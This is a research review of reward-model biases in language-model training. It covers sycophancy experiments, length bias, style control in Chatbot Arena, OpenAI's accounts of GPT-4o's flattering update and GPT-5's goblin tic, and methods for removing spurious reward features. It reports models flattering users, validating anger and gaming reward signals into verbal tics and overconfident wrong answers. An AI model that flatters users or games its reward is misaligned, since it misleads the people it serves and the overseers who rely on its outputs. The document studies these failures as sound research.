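Advice about a quarrel usually cannot be checked the way an answer about a passage or a program can. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied such advice in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that was either endorsing or critical. The endorsing model approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

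In the live chat, people rated the endorsing model's responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. They also trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. But they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where participants felt 43–62% more in the right. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

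Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they valued the endorsement as an impartial opinion, their preference rested partly on a mistake. In the imagined dilemmas, participants also did not know that others had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These ratings are therefore not evidence of a genuine preference, but they do not rule one out, because some participants may have wanted support whether or not they deserved it.

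The study's design limits what the ratings can show. The study included no neutral reply, so it compared endorsement only with open disapproval, which people might dislike for its own sake. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody made the side-by-side choices used to train reward models. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

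*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which participants also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic, but they did not test this by training a model on their participants' ratings. Existing preference data support this only weakly. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, related work on four preference datasets found social sycophancy only slightly more often in the preferred responses. The margin may be small because many datasets contain few conversations in which the rater has a personal stake in being right.

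### When people want the longer answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of a response into two parts. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, estimated by conditional entropy. On this account, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

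Most of their tests used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. When they repeated an answer three times, tripling its length without adding information, it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be detailed beat its ordinary answers, while concise ones lost to them. Against the ordinary answers, the win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words.

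Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 language model experts from the technology industry. They compared GPT-4's answers first with its ordinary answers and then with answers in the same 200-word length band. The last column below gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses GPT-4's verdicts to estimate how often an answer would win if length had no effect.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's choices, ordinary comparison | People's choices, similar length | AlpacaEval's length-controlled estimate |
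|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

Detailed answers lost about half of their advantage when the other answer was of similar length. Hu and colleagues consider the length-controlled estimate unreliable because it differs so much from people's choices in the ordinary comparison, for example 35.2% against 10.8% for concise answers. But the estimate is supposed to remove the effect of length, so it is fairer to compare it with the middle column, where the differences are between 2 and 10 points. Developers can use the first column to see which answer people would choose, and the middle column as a closer measure of the quality of an answer for its length.

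Hu's participants favoured the longer answers, whereas Bharadwaj's raters chose the longer version in only about a third of pairs. These results are compatible because Bharadwaj's longer versions said much the same as the shorter ones, while Hu's detailed answers could add content. People apparently like additional content and dislike padding, so neither a fixed reward for length nor a fixed penalty would match what they want. Hu's experiment does not show whether the extra content was accurate or useful, and specialists in language models may want more detail than other users.

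Chatbot Arena's developers faced the same problem when they ranked chatbots by users' votes. The usual ranking fits a Bradley-Terry model that gives each chatbot a single strength. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds terms for the style of the two answers:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ · z.

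For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), measured in tokens. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The regression estimates all the strengths and style coefficients together.

Suppose chatbot A is stronger than chatbot B by 0.4, B's answers are three times as long, and γ is 1.2. Then z is −0.5, the log odds are 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and A wins 45% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would place B above A, and controlling for style would reverse that order. In the real votes, length had a larger effect than any other style feature. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

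If B's longer answers explained more, some of the 0.6 in the example reflects their substance and not a mistake by voters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Style control separates the part of a score associated with length from the rest, but it does not show which part users wanted.

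LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by preference in July 2026. The same month, it introduced rankings that use reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. The accuracy ranking can expose errors that voters missed, but the reward models may inherit those errors.

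### How to test whether a preference is genuine

A simple model helps to compare the possible tests. Suppose that a rater's choice depends on how likely each answer seems to be right and on how it reads:

log odds of choosing A over B = v · (p_A − p_B) + τ.

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the rater gives to each answer being right, v is how much being right matters to the rater, and τ is the appeal of A's style for its own sake. In one example, the answers are equally accurate but A is more assertive. If the assertive wording raises p_A from 0.5 to 0.7 while p_B stays at 0.5, v is 2 and τ is 0.1, then the log odds of choosing A are 0.5 and raters choose A 62% of the time. If they knew that the answers were equally accurate, they would choose A 52% of the time, and only this small preference for A is genuine.

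Varying one feature alone measures the total of 0.5, which includes the effects of both false beliefs and taste. Even a perfect counterfactual pair would not separate the two.

**Giving raters facts or time** can separate errors from taste. If the share choosing A fell from 62% to 52% once raters knew how accurate the answers were, most of the original preference was an error. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers but did not have evaluators judge again after seeing them, so they measured the errors but not any taste that might remain. This test can also influence raters, because asking them to look for factual errors implies that errors are important, which may raise v as well as correct their beliefs.

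**Asking again later** lets people judge a response using what they have since learned from experience. Someone who has cooked from a recipe can judge it better than someone who has only read it. However, the response may also have changed how the person judges. If a chatbot persuaded someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still rate its advice highly a month later because they still believe it. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how long their participants' approval would have lasted.

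Measuring outcomes does not depend on the rater's opinion. A program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. But it requires a goal that the person accepts, which for Wen's evaluators was correctness. In Cheng's experiments, a lower willingness to apologise is a bad outcome only if the participant owed an apology. Participants' stated intentions may also differ from what they later do.

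A stronger experiment on personal advice would combine these tests. Researchers could show participants an endorsing reply and a critical one, tell them how outsiders had judged the dilemma, and ask which reply they want. Some weeks later, they could ask both people in the conflict how it had turned out. Participants who still wanted the endorsement, knowing that it was not an impartial verdict, would have a genuine preference for support.

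### Are people's choices the only standard?

All of these tests assume that a choice can be mistaken. One could argue instead that the true reward is whatever people choose. Nobody else has direct access to a person's wants, and a developer who appeals to what users would choose if they knew better can pick the answer that suits the company. For example, Community Alignment's raters often rejected responses that emphasised sustainability. A developer who cared about sustainability could call those raters uninformed, but they may just have wanted advice about clothes. People also value presentation, and Li and colleagues write that human preference depends on how something is said as well as what is said.

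People's choices depend on the conditions under which they make them. A person may approve an answer after three minutes and reject it after an hour. Someone has to decide which verdict will train the reward model, so relying on choices does not keep the developer's judgement out. Relying on choices also leaves no room for people to say that they made a mistake. Wen's evaluators were trying to identify correct answers, so those who approved wrong ones failed by a standard they had already accepted.

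The alternative is to define the true reward by informed judgement. People usually want an answer for some purpose, and if they choose one because they falsely believe it serves that purpose, the choice is poor evidence of what they want. Wen and colleagues use a version of this standard, an "oracle reward" that represents what developers really want a model to achieve. They note that it typically comes from experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive for training at scale.

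But experts may want different things from the people they stand in for. In the earlier study of long answers, experts cared more about completeness than crowd workers did. A user with only a minute may have good reason to choose an answer they can read in that time, even if an expert with an afternoon would choose a different one. Some wants also don't depend on facts, so a person who wants encouragement may still want it after learning more.

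These are good reasons not to replace users with experts, but weaker reasons not to inform users. A narrower standard would give users the facts they consider relevant and let them weigh those facts. Under this standard, a reward model should reward a list that makes a travel route easier to follow and encouragement that a user knowingly asks for, but it should not reward confident wording for making a false answer look true.

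What people want from personal advice remains hard to determine because they may not know which facts are missing. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want an ally, an outside opinion or both. Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who wanted an outside opinion could therefore rate such a reply highly without noticing what it left out.

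## Deployed systems: flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

Commercial chatbots usually learn from several reward signals, and companies seldom explain which signal produced which habit. OpenAI has done so twice for ChatGPT. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the chatbot flatter people, and a year later it explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. It traced each habit at least partly to a reward signal, but users had shown a preference only for the flattery.

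### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched the previous May and revised several times since. Each revision combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and newer training data.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, to limit the damage.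 On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI identified a specific change, the addition of a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

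These ratings differ from the comparisons used to train a standard reward model because the user rates one response without seeing an alternative, and has usually written the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that shared false beliefs encourage sycophancy most in this situation. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

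OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change seemed safe. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.5 less than a candid one, and the reference policy flatters 10% of the time. At an optimisation strength of t = 5, the optimal policy flatters 0.9% of the time. Suppose developers then test three changes, each of which raises the relative score of flattery by 0.2. Any one alone increases flattery to 2.4%, which a general test of quality could easily miss. All three together make flattery score 0.1 more than candour, and its share rises to 15%. The odds of flattery depend exponentially on the difference in score, so the effects of the changes multiply.

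This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Staff also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though they had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs ratings are a likely contributor but have not been shown to be the only cause.

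### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering math, coding, chat, personality and other areas. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI judges them by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had added thumbs ratings to training. If users preferred flattering answers, training would make the model flatter them more, and their extra approval would count as an improvement in the A/B tests.

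The only warning came from internal experts, who talk with each new model before its launch. Some said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed good metrics against a few people's impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

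Most of the changes that followed concerned the release process. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let some users opt in to early testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback. That could discourage flattery that users come to regret, but not flattery that permanently convinces them.

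Dedicated tests can detect changes that general approval ratings miss. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used on two of its models. About 4,000 automated investigations of each model rated its sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60. Developers can use a score like this to check whether a new model is more sycophantic than the last, but finding the responsible reward takes a different kind of investigation.

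### Goblins in the "Nerdy" personality

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it promised to let users choose from several default personalities. One it later offered was called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world and uses humour to undercut pretension.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, which Wu and colleagues define as recurrent expressions only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked that the check include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

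Creature words became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

That concentration did not show that a reward was responsible, since a prompt that asks for playful language may produce whimsical metaphors without further training. It also did not explain the third of the mentions that came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

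### Comparing outputs to the same task

OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause in responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, the company's coding agent, they compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, consistently scored the responses with either word higher.

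Comparing responses to the same task prevents differences between tasks from distorting the result. Suppose half of a model's fantasy stories mention goblins and none of its tax answers do. Every story scores 3 and every tax answer scores 1, regardless of wording. With equal numbers of stories and tax answers, responses that mention goblins average 3 and the rest average about 1.7, which looks like a large reward for goblins. Among the stories alone, those with and without goblins both average 3.

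The Nerdy reward favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the average size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that would produce this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the reward were unrelated to creature words and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. The researchers also examined other reward signals, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely. But the signal that stood out was for the Nerdy personality, which produced most of the goblins, so coincidence is not a good explanation.

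It is less clear that the reward depended on the words themselves. Responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have been higher for that reason. A counterfactual pair could settle this, for example by replacing a "little goblin" in a piece of code with a "little bug" and scoring both versions, but OpenAI does not describe such a test.

The covariance identity implies that training would make goblins more common either way, and the advantage need not be large. At t = 5, an average advantage of 0.2 would multiply the odds of a goblin by 2.7, which is about the size of the increase after GPT-5.1.

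OpenAI looked for the cause of a habit that people had already noticed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help developers find an unwanted pressure before users complain, if they think to measure the trait.

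### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI had to explain why goblins also appeared without it. Its researchers tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt, they would have roughly tripled without it too, say from 0.03% to 0.09%.

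Transfer is a plausible explanation because the same network produces both kinds of response. Training that adjusts its weights to make mentions of goblins more probable under one prompt may also make them more probable under others. However, another reward that slightly favoured creature words in ordinary conversations could also have contributed. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

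Researchers outside the company can study this kind of transfer in open models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how habits learned in fine-tuning carry over to other contexts. For one of its training sets, it had a small open model answer 10,000 prompts as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions goblins, and kept only the responses that mentioned them. In one of these, a user asks for the time in Perth and the response mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

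The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward for playful style makes the model mention goblins more often, some responses that mention them become training examples, and the next model mentions goblins more readily.

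A model trained to imitate a random sample of its own responses would, on average, mention goblins as often as before, so the rate rises only if the selection of examples or a later reward favours goblins. Suppose that goblins appear in 1% of all responses, but in 3% of those that score highly enough for reuse. If the next model learns to match those examples, it will mention goblins in 3% of responses when reinforcement learning begins. A reward that triples the odds would then raise the rate to about 8.5%. The KL penalty would not undo the first increase, because it measures change from a reference policy that already mentions goblins at the 3% rate.

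Developers may also reuse these responses as preference data. If goblins appear more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, a reward model trained on the data could learn to favour goblins even in conversations without the Nerdy personality.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Much of that drop required no change to the model, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions. If its users' conversations had come to resemble everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

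For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. The researchers found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how often an expression appears and how often it appears without good reason, since a count alone would include legitimate uses, such as creature words in an answer about pond life.

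These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The reward for the Nerdy personality had already added many examples with goblins and gremlins to GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and removing the personality from the product did not remove those examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

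OpenAI's staff noticed the habit when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added an instruction not to mention creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users found the instruction after the model's release in April. OpenAI published its explanation soon afterwards. The instruction suppresses the habit but does not train it out of the model. For users who want the goblin references, OpenAI provided a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

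### What users wanted in each case

People's approval was part of the problem with GPT-4o. Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version, and Cheng's experiments found that people gave higher ratings to advice that endorsed what they had done. A reward model that predicted thumbs ratings more accurately might have rewarded flattery just as much, because users sometimes rated flattering responses higher.

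OpenAI's accounts do not show whether that approval was a rater error or a genuine preference. The company concluded that users' immediate reactions were the wrong standard, but it published no evidence of what those users thought later or would have chosen with better information.

There is no comparable evidence that people wanted goblins. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and users who chose Nerdy had asked for playful language, but not for the same creature again and again. People who never chose Nerdy had not asked for playfulness at all. Creature words were at most one way to be playful, and outside Nerdy they were a spurious feature by almost any standard. A reward that judged playfulness more accurately could have prevented this problem without overriding anyone's preferences.

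*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast. To produce a model that worked goblins into its explanations, it had to replace the responses to about 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset with new pairs in which the preferred response mentioned goblins. Sycophancy, however, emerged from direct preference optimisation on the original data.

The two habits were also difficult to test for, but for opposite reasons. Sycophancy was a known risk, but measuring it requires judging whether praise or agreement is deserved. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but nobody had a reason to count them until a researcher happened to notice a few. A fixed list of known biases would have helped with testing for sycophancy but not for goblins.

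### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI is the only source for what happened during training in both cases. It has not released the reward models, the training runs or the data behind its figures, so nobody else can repeat the goblin audit or test how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI also published both explanations after the behavior had drawn public attention. Habits that it corrected quietly or never found would not appear in such accounts, so the two cases cannot show how common the problem is.

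It is also uncertain whether scalar reward models were responsible. OpenAI did not explain how it converted thumbs ratings into a reward or how the primary reward signal worked, and in the goblin case it referred only to a "reward signal". The scorer in that case may have been a reward model trained on human comparisons, and raters may have preferred playful responses that happened to mention creatures. It may instead have been a language model instructed to judge how well a response fitted the Nerdy personality, which could have treated goblins as a sign of playfulness even if people had no preference for them. Rewriting the instructions might be enough to correct such a judge, but a reward model would need different comparisons.

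A learned reward can produce a tic of this kind. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a policy for clinical counselling using only the scores of a preference reward model. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Repeated patterns also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which most reward models do not score.

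## Interventions: removing spurious features from the reward

If a feature is spurious, developers should be able to stop rewarding it without making the policy worse. This is an imperfect test of whether a feature is spurious, because removing it from the reward may also remove useful information or change the policy in ways that nobody measures.

Most interventions target length, which is easy to count. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, reviewed 30 works on reducing such biases. None had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

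### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest fix is to subtract a penalty for every token. For a response of n tokens, the reward becomes r(x, y) − λ · n/100, where developers choose λ. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) instead estimates the correction from the scores. It fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length. A response then gains only by scoring higher than others of similar length. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained on the corrected scores had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original scores.

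The method assumes that the true reward is unrelated to length. This assumption fails in the two-feature example, where quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. The example's reward model scores a response as 0.43 · s + 0.29 · l, where s is a noisy reading of quality and l is length. A straight line fitted to this score against length has a slope of 0.50 rather than 0.29, because longer responses also tend to be better. Subtracting the line leaves 0.43 · s − 0.21 · l, which penalises length and lowers accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 77.3% to 69.2%.

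Whether the correction improves the policy depends on the true reward. If only quality matters, the correction lowers the gain in true reward at 4.15 nats from 2.18 to 1.63. If unusual length also lowers the true reward, making it q − 0.3l², the correction raises the gain at 4.15 nats from 1.09 to 1.63, because responses no longer grow longer during optimisation. Below about 1 nat, the correction lowers the gain in both cases, so whether it helps can also depend on how much the policy is optimised.

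### Separate heads, and prompts that call for length

ODIN (2024) separates length from quality during reward model training. The model has two output heads, final layers that each turn the same internal representation into a number. One head learns to correlate with length, and the other, the quality head, learns not to. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the quality head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy. The resulting policies also outscored those trained on an ordinary reward model when their responses were equally long.

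One objection to removing length from the reward is that some prompts call for it. When someone asks for an essay, a reward model without a length head may not score an essay above a paragraph. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that removing length with two heads more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response. Balancing the training data so that longer responses no longer won more often also more than doubled it.

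Their adaptive method keeps both heads and learns how much length should count for each prompt:

score = quality head + w(x) · length head.

The weight w depends only on the prompt, so it can be large for an essay and close to zero for a yes-or-no question. The table compares policies trained with each repair against a baseline policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The baseline policy's responses averaged 261 tokens. GPT-4o judged the responses and could declare a tie.

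| Repair | Mean length in tokens | Repaired policy won | Repaired policy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive weight | 228 | 37% | 28% |

These results suggest that length is not wholly spurious, since the only repair that helped was the one that kept some credit for it. But repairs that produced longer responses also ranked higher, which would happen if GPT-4o simply preferred longer answers. The result for the adaptive method comes from a single training run. Its weight is learned from the same kind of comparisons that produced the original bias, so if raters mistakenly favour long answers to medical questions, the method will learn that medical questions need long answers.

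### Breaking cues that do not depend on the prompt

*RRM* targets many shortcuts at once by adding pairs to the training data. Each added pair includes a response written for a different prompt, which is always labeled worse than the response written for the pair's own prompt. Suppose a long recipe beat a short one in the original data. In an added pair, the prompt is a question about the French Revolution, and the long recipe loses to a short answer because the recipe is off topic. Over many such pairs, relevance to the prompt predicts the winner better than length, which has no predictive value.

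Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%, while its responses became shorter. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The added pairs weaken every cue that works without the prompt, including qualities people value, such as clear writing. The method cannot distinguish these from artefacts such as length. The original pairs also remain in the training data and still favour the old cues. This may be why RRM did not stop the reward model from favouring the word "AI" in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

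### Making the score independent of a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a named feature and penalise the reward model if its scores vary with that feature. For length, they sort responses into bins, such as short, medium and long, and minimise

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. This unconditional version pushes long and short responses towards the same distribution of scores, even if long ones are more often better. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so long responses can still score higher on average if they are chosen more often.

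In one test, Wang and colleagues used questions to which the user suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained policies on the resulting reward models and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

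The measure exaggerates the improvement because it counts a prompt only if all 50 responses contain the phrase. If responses were independent and the rate were the same for every prompt, 19.8% would correspond to the phrase appearing in 96.8% of all responses. The user's suggestion was always correct in this dataset, so the phrase was never false. The experiment shows that the penalty can make a planted phrase less common, but it didn't test whether the penalty makes a policy correct a mistaken user.

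The two versions also performed differently on sentiment classification. In the training data, all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty raised the policy's accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for future work and acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to ignore a feature.

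Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the feature. Their network splits its internal representation of a response into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part for everything else. A second output head, the adversary, tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part. In simplified form, the main network minimises

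preference loss + λ₁ · reconstruction error − λ₂ · adversary's loss.

The minus sign trains the network to make the adversary fail, which removes information about the choices from the non-causal part. The reconstruction term preserves the original information across the two parts, and further terms limit how much each part can hold.

Policies trained on this reward model averaged 89.6% on five mathematics test sets outside the training distribution, compared with 83.1% for a standard reward model and 88.5% for the best alternative. Yang and colleagues also ran a test like Wang's, adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in testing. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and theirs by 1.7.

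It is not clear why the method works. If length or a stock phrase helps predict the raters' choices, the preference loss pushes the network to keep that feature in the causal part, and the adversary pushes the network to remove it from the other part. In the phrase test, if the phrase was added to each response independently, picking the response with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither have it, would be right in 80% of training pairs. The standard reward model was right in only about 71% of clean test pairs, so the phrase was probably a better guide than anything the model had learned about content. The limit on information may have reduced the network's use of the phrase, but nothing in the objective identifies the phrase as spurious.

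### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a language model judged responses selected by an ensemble to be significantly better than those selected by a single reward model. But the ensembles still favoured longer summaries, because their members shared that bias.

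Simple arithmetic explains both results. Suppose each of five reward models makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each adds 0.5 to the score of a long response. Averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.45 but leaves the bonus at 0.5, so the bonus goes from half the size of a typical error to slightly larger than one. Taking the lowest of the five scores would not remove the bonus either, because all five include it.

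Training the members of a reward model ensemble from different base models would help with biases that come from pretraining. If they all learn from the same preference comparisons, though, it would not help with a bias in that data.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Even an intervention that removes a spurious feature may have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check general ability.

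| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Confidence and accuracy stayed roughly the same after training without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the fix had worked. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

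Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that training instead pushed the policy to get reward through confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour confidence.

The results support only part of this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. Most of the growth came from the policy giving more wrong answers, which greater confidence does not explain. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. The loss of accuracy is clear only at λ = 8 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.52), and at λ = 4 it could be due to chance.

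### Classifying the outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward model and one against the repaired model. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
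| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They use a separate label, audit-distribution sensitivity, when the outcome depends on which responses the developers used to estimate the correction. For example, a correction may succeed with a length curve fitted to one set of responses but overcorrect with a curve fitted to another.

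The definition of "substitution" covers any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease, whether or not that change caused the loss of true reward. The policy need not have replaced one way of earning reward with another, even though the word suggests it did. If a length penalty made a policy both better and less sycophantic, the result would count as a contaminated success.

### Why an audit cannot tell the outcomes apart

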